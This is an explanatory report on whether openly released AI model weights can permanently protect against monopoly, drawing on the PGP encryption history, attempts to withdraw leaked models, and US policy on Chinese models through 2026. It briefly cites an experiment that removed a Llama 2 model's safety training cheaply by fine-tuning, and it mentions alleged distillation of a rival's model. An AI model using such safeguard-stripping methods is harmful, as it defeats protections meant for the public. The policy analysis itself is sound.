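# Open release of AI models as a permanent safeguard against monopoly

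## What open release is, and why permanence is claimed as a benefit

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is, once trained, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer passes enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve its outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. In an open release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, and the model is called open-weight. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Users send it text through a website or programming interface and get answers back, but never have the model itself.

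Open-weight and open-source mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Licences also vary. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, declines to call Meta's Llama 2 models open-source because their licence does not meet all ten criteria for open-source software. So someone can keep a copy of a model permanently and still lack the right to use it as they like or the means to build the next one.

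Training compute is the work of making a model, and the developer pays for it once. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. Inference compute is the work of running the finished model, and someone pays for it with every question. Someone who downloads a model's weights therefore avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. They also need machines with enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, while a good consumer graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, costs far less than the original training. Toh and Jain cite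 an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

### What the developer keeps and what it gives up

According to Toh and Jain, a company that runs its own closed model can monitor usage, limit how much each user asks of the model, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Once somebody downloads a model's weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The new holder can fine-tune it, strip out its safety behaviour, compress it for cheaper hardware and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can still monitor and update the version on its own servers. It can also sue over breaches of its licence, though Özcan and colleagues doubt that this is much use, citing reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military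 work that the licence explicitly forbade.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse an open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, also states that nobody can recall released weights. For people who worry about misuse, this is the main problem. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that it puts the whole burden on what developers do before release. Ordinary mistakes are also harder to correct, because a company can roll out a fix for a closed model to every user at once, whereas a fix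 for an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

The same powers are a risk to customers. A developer that can revoke a criminal's access can also revoke a journalist's or a foreign hospital's. It can raise the price or retire the version a firm has built its products on, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a partly similar argument in a 2024 essay, and an open letter of July 2026 presented permanence as a protection.

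Tse and colleagues sort the benefits claimed for open weights into transparency, research, wider adoption and the diffusion of power. Most of these benefits do not require permanence. A researcher could audit a model, or a small language community could adapt one, under a licence that expired after three years. Protection against a monopolist could not rely on such a licence, because the monopolist would want it to end just when others needed it.

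### Commitment and insurance

The step from "nobody can take this back" to "this protects us from monopoly" runs together two ideas that work quite differently.

One is commitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described in *An Essay on Bargaining* as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes how Schelling's insight entered Cold War strategy as "tying hands", which means making it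 impossible or too damaging to go back on one's word.

Schelling applies the idea to promises. A corporation's legal "right" to be sued lets it borrow money, because nobody would lend to it otherwise. He says a party needs a promise whenever it doesn't control the final action and the other side has some incentive to cheat.

A developer that openly releases a model permanently gives up the ability to withdraw it, but remains free to withhold its successors. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it without a promise from the developer. They would need a promise to be sure of getting the next model, and the download doesn't include one. The developer could commit itself in other ways, such as by signing a contract with penalties or staking its reputation, which Schelling considers a potent means of commitment if a public is watching and more dealings lie ahead. A company with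 ten open releases would put its reputation at risk by withholding the eleventh, but it could roughly estimate the loss and decide that withholding the model is worth it.

Open release can serve as insurance for people who download a model's weights. If the developer doubles its prices, goes bankrupt or obeys an order to cut off a country, those people still have a working model. This protection doesn't depend on the developer's intentions, and a leaked copy would work just as well. But someone who downloaded a 2024 model still has only a 2024 model when they need it, however much better other models have become.

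*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers a firm with a monopoly on a new product that customers must spend money to adopt. Once they have spent it, the firm can easily exploit them, and it cannot guarantee that its prices will stay low. If customers foresee this and the setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later. An open-weight release is a similar commitment. A business that builds on the model knows that it can move to another host (a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access) if the developer's terms get worse. For the model already released, the developer's commitment therefore protects the customer.

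### Lock-in and entrenched control

Advocates of open release usually have one of two harms in mind, and often shift from one to the other. Vendor lock-in is a customer's dependence on a single supplier because switching would cost too much. Control is entrenched when a few companies or governments hold power that others can no longer realistically contest or reverse.

A downloaded model looks like a good remedy for lock-in. The customer needs a model that is good enough for its task, and either a choice of hosts or hardware to run it on. A hospital that uses a model to transcribe doctors' notes loses nothing when a better model appears elsewhere, because its notes are no harder to transcribe than before.

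Entrenched control is a matter of relative position, so having an adequate model may not be enough to contest it. If a dominant actor has a better model and a hundred times the hardware to run it on, having last year's weights may change very little for the rivals, dissidents or smaller states who want to challenge its power. The dominant actor can download those weights too, and what anyone can do with them still depends on what else they own. The permanence of a released model therefore settles much of the first worry but rather little of the second.

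### Bostrom's analysis of 2017

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through much of this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when he knew of no academic work directly on the question. By openness he chiefly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. His definition does not include released weights, so his conclusions need some adapting before they apply to them.

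He thought the short-run case was fairly simple. Software and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so giving them away spreads existing techniques faster. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public. Technically skilled users with hardware would benefit most directly, and others would benefit through the products those users build.

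In the medium run, the effect of openness depends on incentives. A rule that forced every developer to be open might shrink the monopoly profits that pay for research. But Bostrom lists reasons firms would still innovate: copying takes time, researchers like to publish, and a firm can give away software to sell something that goes with it, such as consulting. He concluded that one developer's voluntary openness would plausibly speed progress, while the effect of a general rule was ambiguous. Özcan and colleagues report the same motive among today's open-weight developers, who may release models to boost demand for their other products. Whether they keep releasing successors depends partly on this motive, which lasts only as long as the releases benefit those products.

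In his long-run analysis, Bostrom considers who ends up with power over very advanced AI. He accepts the anti-monopoly argument that if everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits. But he argues that developers would then compete mainly on computing power and data. Influence would follow existing wealth and political power more closely, because money buys computers and governments can control them to some extent.

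Bostrom illustrates a complication with a toy model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so its advantage over the lone researcher is (*q*/*p*)^*k*. If *ry* = 0.1 and the group has ten members, values chosen only for illustration, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when the job takes one idea and about 13,000 times as likely when it takes five. Secrecy therefore favours large groups, because every team must find all the ideas itself, while openness supplies all but the last idea and gives small teams a real chance. Whether openness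 strengthens established powers thus depends on whether hardware or ideas turn out to be the scarce resource, and Bostrom does not claim to know which.

He thought a wider spread of power had drawbacks as well as benefits. In a close race, the leader cannot easily pause for, say, six months of safety work without losing the lead to someone less careful. And the more independent actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be willing to use a technology that favours attackers over defenders. He judged that the way a closer race changes the distribution of power would, on balance, increase the total risk of existential catastrophe. He found openness easier to defend if one gives priority to people alive today.

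Bostrom also argues that early openness might create a norm, or commitments that developers "cannot later easily back out of", and that rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to race. He finds that being open now and closing when the technology becomes dangerous would defeat much of the purpose: "If a policy of openness is reversible, it cannot serve as a credible commitment". This is awkward for open weights, because a company cannot take back a released model but can reverse its policy of releasing models as easily as any other policy.

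### Five conditions

For open release to work as a permanent safeguard, rather than a convenience while it lasts, five things have to hold:

1. Copies survive attempts to withdraw them.
2. Holders can lawfully and practically use them.
3. Holders have the compute to run them.
4. The models are close enough to the frontier, the most capable AI that exists at the time, to matter.
5. Successors keep coming.

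The cases in the following sections test these conditions. Almost everybody in the debate accepts that copies survive, including those who regret it. The other four conditions are more doubtful. An individual may ignore a licence or a ban, but a bank or a public hospital generally will not, so an illegal copy protects far fewer people than a legal one. CSET warns that many actors lack the hardware to use or adapt open models at scale. As for the frontier, the capability lag (the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones) has narrowed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and by February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at under a year on prominent benchmarks. A year's lag matters little to a hospital transcribing its notes, but it could be decisive for somebody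 defending a network against an attacker with the newest model.

Relief from lock-in needs the first three conditions and a modest version of the fourth. Protection against entrenched control seems to need all five, for as long as the danger lasts. The conditions also conflict with each other. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to serve, which they find partly reassuring about misuse because it keeps out most malicious actors. It also keeps out most people who want open models as insurance. The closer an open model comes to the frontier, the more reason its developer, or its developer's government, has to make it the last one released openly.

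## PGP, 1991 to 2000: encryption software released to forestall a ban

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) because he feared that the US government would soon suppress such software. Copies spread around the world, nobody managed to withdraw them, and by January 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls on exporting encryption. This is an obvious precedent for open release as a safeguard, but the release was only one of several causes of the policy change, and PGP had advantages that a large AI model lacks.

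Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems the sender and the recipient shared one secret key, so they first needed a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography gives each person two keys. People use the public one to lock messages to its owner, and only the owner's secret key opens them. Zimmermann chose RSA, a public-key method, for PGP. Because RSA is slow, PGP scrambled each message by a faster method with a new random key, and used RSA only to lock that key to the recipient. Zimmermann (1991), in *PGP User's Guide*, called the result "RSA public key cryptography for the masses".

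### The bill and the release

Zimmermann was worried about a single paragraph in an anti-crime bill that Senator Joseph Biden sponsored. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 266* (1991) declares it "the sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment and services should ensure that the government can obtain the plain text of messages when the law authorises it. The official description says that the section would not amend the wiretap laws and merely "encourages" companies to cooperate. Zimmermann knew that it was non-binding, but he took it as a sign of what Congress would do next.

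Zimmermann says in *Why I Wrote PGP* that this bill led him to publish the program for free that year. He reasoned that the government could not easily suppress software people already had. He also thought that if many people used it routinely, outlawing it would become politically harder, because encryption would no longer look like something only criminals want. Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private* quotes him saying years later that "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground". So he was counting on popularity as well as permanence, since copies that few people used would have survived a ban without making it harder to pass.

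Zimmermann also had a more mundane reason to charge nothing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had patented RSA, and he would have owed a licence fee if he had sold PGP.

Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program. On 5 June he sent it to friends to distribute. One posted it to Peacenet, a network used by political activists all over the world. Another, Kelly Goen, put it on many dial-up bulletin boards and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, admits he thought this label controlled where Usenet sent the file, but it was only advisory and the file went everywhere Usenet reached. About a week after the release, he estimated that tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. Danish (1991), in *Boulder Man Wants to Keep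 Out Hackers*, repeated this figure without checking it. Reason's *Code Blues* reports that copies reached London and Moscow "in a short time".

### The patent dispute

The patent's licensees were the first to try to contain PGP. Before the release, Zimmermann had asked Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, for a free licence. Bidzos refused because he had already sold licences to other firms and didn't want to undercut them. Zimmermann released PGP anyway, and wrote in the manual that he was providing it for educational use and that users were responsible for licensing the algorithm.

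According to *Cypher Wars*, Bidzos then pressed CompuServe and America Online to take PGP off their systems, and universities to remove it from their computers and keep it away from students. He could not stop PGP from spreading, but he could make it a legal risk for any organisation that worried about patents. A business that wanted to avoid that risk needed a licensed version, and by September 1993 a Phoenix company called ViaCrypt was planning to sell one.

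### The criminal investigation

US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony. Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993. That September a grand jury subpoenaed ViaCrypt and Austin Code Works, a Texas firm that sold a version of PGP to software developers. According to a news report at the time, *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, the jury wanted all their records on PGP's international distribution.

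Prosecutors had to settle whether Zimmermann had put the program on the internet, and whether posting a file on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. He maintained that other people had posted it. In January 1996 the US Attorney's office closed the investigation without charges and gave no reasons. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," according to *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a post on the Cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography activists. In *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, guessed that his client might have broken no law, or that the government might have feared a judge would rule that posting was not exporting.

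Irrevocable publication protects the work but not its author. The investigation did not affect the copies of PGP already released. By Zimmermann's account, it made the program more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour and attracting the press. But it made him careful about what he said in public. When he thanked PGP's volunteers in print in 1994, he left out Hal Finney, who lived in the United States, where prosecutors could easily reach him. He also kept quiet about his hope that people would use PGP against repressive governments, since a prosecutor could have cited it as proof of intent.

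### Printed code and the Bernstein case

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, which a reader abroad could scan and turn back into software. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explains that the State Department had already allowed the export of another book containing cryptographic source code, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, and that it would be politically awkward to forbid the export of a book on sale in any bookshop. He applied for export clearance on that basis. From 1996 onwards, export rules exempted source code on paper but covered the same text on a floppy disk, although officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

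Daniel Bernstein challenged this distinction in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" the code, his academic paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then found the licensing rules unconstitutional. After President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, she struck down the new rules as well, in 1997.

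In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers write it for each other to read, much as mathematicians write equations. It also held that a government that makes people get permission before they publish must accept tight limits, including a short deadline and prompt review by a court. The encryption rules lacked these limits. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, a case referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

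The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Judge Betty Fletcher replied for the majority that, on this view, "one drop" of functionality would cancel any constitutional protection. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics like Bernstein use code to convey ideas, but thought that the overwhelming majority of people want encryption code for what it does and could not read it. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs, which leaves room for doubt about whether the ruling covers AI weights.

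This opinion never took legal effect, though people often cite it as having established that code is speech. The Department of Commerce announced at once that its rules remained in force while it considered a further appeal. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the appeals judges sent the case back to Patel. In 2002 a government lawyer told her that officials would not enforce several of the remaining provisions, and she dismissed the suit the following year without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. A law professor's commentary, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), calls this a "strategic amelioration of rules whenever they looked about to be struck down". The leading precedent became *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which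 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

### The rules of January 2000

The White House announced a new export policy on 16 September 1999, four months after an appeals court ruled for Bernstein and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into law on 14 January. Companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers, usually after a technical review. Publicly available source code needed no review, and its publisher only had to email the bureau a web address or a copy by the time of export. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. Embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and Cuba, stayed in place.

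This settled the matter for PGP, nearly nine years after the "US only" posting. Zimmermann thinks PGP's spread "must have worked", along with years of public outcry and industry pressure.

The evidence supports something like that division, though it doesn't show how large each share was. The resolution in Senate Bill 266 failed because civil liberties groups and industry protested, shortly after PGP came out and too soon for the program's popularity to have mattered much. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones whose keys it would keep on file. The computer industry opposed it almost unanimously. PGP encrypted files and email, so it was no help against the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which required telephone companies to build in remote wiretapping. On exports, American firms had an interest in selling abroad, and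 the Bureau of Export Administration promised them "new opportunities" in its summary of the new policy. IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup were among those that filed comments on the rule with the bureau, but they did so after it came out, which shows that they cared about the outcome but not that they caused it. The litigation probably mattered too, since the government twice rewrote its rules while Bernstein was winning.

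More immediately, the release meant that anyone with a copy of PGP could use it throughout the 1990s, while firms waited for licences and Bernstein waited for court rulings. According to Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, its users included human rights workers in Guatemala and the Balkans and political opponents of the government in Burma. He also reports that Robert Morris Sr., a retired official of the National Security Agency, told him that the agency had worried less about the program than about its source code, which would teach many people how to write their own. These are Zimmermann's accounts of his own program, and some are second-hand, but they fit with the rest of the record. No action by the courts or Congress would have helped those users in time.

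### Why a copy was enough

PGP met the practical conditions for a lasting safeguard with unusual ease. Anyone with an IBM-type personal computer could run it. Creating a large key on an old machine could take hours, but a user had to do this only once. After that, encryption was "just simple arithmetic", as Zimmermann put it in a 1996 declaration for the Bernstein case.

An old copy also stayed useful against a much stronger opponent. If an attacker's only option is to try every possible key, each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A rival email standard of 1991 used 56-bit keys, which allow about 72 quadrillion possibilities. PGP soon moved to a cipher with 128-bit keys, which allow 2^72 (nearly five sextillion) times as many. An intelligence agency with a thousand times more computers than its competitors gains the equivalent of about ten bits, and a user can add far more than that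 with little extra computation.

This holds only if the cipher has no hidden flaw. Zimmermann had designed the first version of PGP alone and in a hurry, and version 2.0 replaced it fifteen months later with much better cryptography. The third advantage was that he had published the source code, so volunteers in several countries could read, correct and extend it on their own machines. They adapted PGP to almost every kind of computer and translated it into about ten languages. By late 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original code remained.

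Once released, a large AI model's weights spread as freely as PGP did, and volunteers can fine-tune them. But the largest models need much more than a household computer, and the holder of an old model has no easy way to cancel out a rival's thousandfold advantage in hardware, as PGP users could by choosing a longer key.

The most important difference between PGP and open AI models may be how easily others can build a successor. PGP's source code gave its volunteers what they needed to write the next version, and the work took mainly time. Model weights don't give their holders a similar start on a substantially better model, which generally requires a new training run. If prosecutors had jailed Zimmermann in 1993, his volunteers could have carried on without him, whereas people who hold the weights of an abandoned model would first have to find data and computers.

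## LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5: attempts to withdraw released weights

Companies tried to withdraw three well-known AI models in 2023 and 2024, but copies of all three stayed in circulation. AI weights might be expected to be easier to withdraw than PGP, which fit on a floppy disk, because they are far larger and most people download them from a few large websites. How openly people could keep using the three models depended mostly on the licence.

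### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's public code repository, saying it would save bandwidth.

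Meta responded with copyright takedown notices. Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after such a notice generally avoids liability for it, so most sites comply without checking whether the claim is valid. GitHub, a code-hosting site, removed a project whose script downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The torrent stayed available, and other users put converted copies on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, where some stayed up for months. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights, because a training program, not a person, sets their values.

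Meanwhile, on 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which compressed each weight to about four bits so that the smallest LLaMA model could run on a laptop.

Some groups still took LLaMA's licence seriously after the weights leaked. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot-like model called Alpaca, and another group had made a similar one called Vicuna. Both published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so a user had to get Meta's weights separately and add the two together to obtain a working model. Two Berkeley researchers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained an imitation called OpenLLaMA from scratch so that people could have a similar model with a licence allowing commercial use. Their effort suggests that the leaked copy did not meet everyone's needs. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with a licence that allowed most businesses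 to use it.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, made by fine-tuning other companies' open models. It put two sizes on Hugging Face and promised a third, with 70 billion weights, within days. By the next day it had taken the files down. The team explained on X that it had missed a required test of how readily the models produced toxic text and would put the files back once it had run the test, but it never re-released them.

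People who had downloaded the models in those few hours uploaded them again. Microsoft had released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the work and is irrevocable for those who follow its terms. Several hosts therefore sold access to the larger model under its own name, which reputable companies would not have done with the leaked LLaMA. Microsoft kept full control only of the 70-billion-weight version, which it had not yet uploaded.

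The episode is also a fair example of what critics of open release fear. Copies spread without the toxicity test, and Microsoft had no way to fix any problems the test might have found.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from text descriptions. Runway, a New York start-up that had helped develop it, published the weights in October 2022. Its partner Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, promptly asked Hugging Face to take the model down as leaked intellectual property, but then dropped the request. At the end of August 2024, Runway deleted the model and everything else it had on Hugging Face without giving a public reason.

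By then, many programs downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, and they failed unless they already had a local copy. Volunteers soon uploaded the same files to a new page, labelled as a mirror unaffiliated with Runway, and users could fix their programs by changing the name of the source.

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence allowed people to redistribute the model, provided they also passed on a list of forbidden uses. It reserved the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but Runway had no technical means of doing that to copies on other people's computers.

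In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the image collection from which Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data came, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Runway never said whether this was why it deleted the model, but the deletion could not make other sites stop distributing it.

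All three models were popular, which probably matters. If a developer deletes a model that only a dozen people downloaded, it may well disappear for good without anybody noticing.

### App stores and hosting sites

Governments and companies have more success when they target the businesses that connect users to a model. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a suddenly popular chatbot, to stop processing Italians' personal data. DeepSeek had claimed, in reply to the authority's questions, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

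The order covered DeepSeek's service, which sent users' messages to servers in China, but not R1, the model behind the app, which DeepSeek had released ten days earlier under a licence that allows commercial use. An Italian firm could still run R1 on its own machines or rent it from Microsoft, which had just added it to its cloud catalogue. A copy running in Milan sends nothing to China, so the privacy regulator arguably got what it wanted. But most people who had used the app would not rent a server, so DeepSeek became harder for them to reach.

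Hugging Face, which played a part in all three withdrawals, may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site and had shared at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

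If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could not alter or delete copies on other people's machines, but it could remove a model from the site, block downloads from a country, or favour models that run best on its own chips. Any of these would disrupt software that fetches models automatically, as Runway's deletion did. Other sites host models, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but a company's software will not download from them unless someone configures it to.

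Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other firms' chips and clouds, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, guaranteed that it would remain an open platform, according to Punto Informatico's *Acquisizione Hugging Face*. Nvidia has a motive to keep its word, because people who run free models need chips, but it would still have the power to break it. Promises that depend on one executive are also fragile. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board.

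### The proposed US ban on Chinese models

The US government has considered acting on several of these intermediaries at once. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials weighed in 2025 to discourage American companies from using Chinese models:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods or technology without a licence.
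- It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.
- The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Two security offices considered publishing a warning about Chinese developers.

These four measures would have made it risky for an identifiable American company to offer or use the files, but would not have deleted any of them. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four.

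The idea returned after 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that performed near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its rivals. American officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Such a ban would have hurt most users more than any action against the weight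 files, because few can run a model that large themselves.

According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. PPC Land (2026) reported that Anthropic has since denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release, and explicitly stated that the scheme does not restrict open models after release. Chinese models remained a separate and unresolved question.

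By mid-October 2026, the United States had not imposed a general commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models, and the Commerce Department had not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress has instead restricted what the government and its suppliers may use. The defence act for the 2026 financial year bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

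Two bills would go further. One, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The other, the Senate's version of the next defence act, names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and extends to "derivative models", those made substantially from a restricted model by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling it. This would close the loophole of changing a model slightly and renaming it. It may be hard to enforce, because a buyer cannot easily tell which model a finished product is based on, so officials would probably have to rely on what contractors declare.

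In November two House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems and for sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This would cover some private operators, but far from all American businesses. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes instead that every model, American or Chinese, should have to pass safety tests before its makers could sell it in the US. Regulators could enforce that against a hosting service or a company, but hardly against someone who downloads the weights by torrent.

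### Export law and published weights

US export rules restrict sending controlled software and technology abroad, or sharing it with foreigners inside the country. The rules don't apply to most material that its owner has published, including anything posted on a public website with no restrictions on passing it on. A licence requirement would make little sense for a file that people abroad can already download.

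The Biden administration kept this exemption when it first tried to control AI weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models, and excluded models whose weights were public. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

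The exemption protects only what is already public. Before release, weights can be controlled like any other technology, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

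The Entity List is poorly suited to blocking foreign models, although Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. The list restricts what Americans can send to a company, and downloading its published weights sends it nothing. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Americans could still download its models afterwards. A listing might scare companies away from a developer, but it does not make it illegal to hold the developer's files.

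Sanctions can bar Americans from any dealings with a company. But the statute behind most US sanctions does not let the president ban imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's campaign against TikTok. Moonshot could argue that a file of weights is also informational material. Congress can override the exception, however. In 2024 it passed a law imposing fines on app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok while a Chinese company owned it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. This law, which targeted distributors rather than users, is probably the closest model for an American ban on distributing Chinese weights.

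Computing power is much easier to restrict than a published file, because someone has to supply it. The rule that ended the 2025 controls also requires a licence to export advanced chips for any data centre that would give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. They also say that better defences against distillation helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship. If these estimates are right, American policy is slowing the release of new Chinese models without affecting those already released.

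### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, the withdrawn Bernstein opinion is the natural precedent, and other courts have cited it widely.

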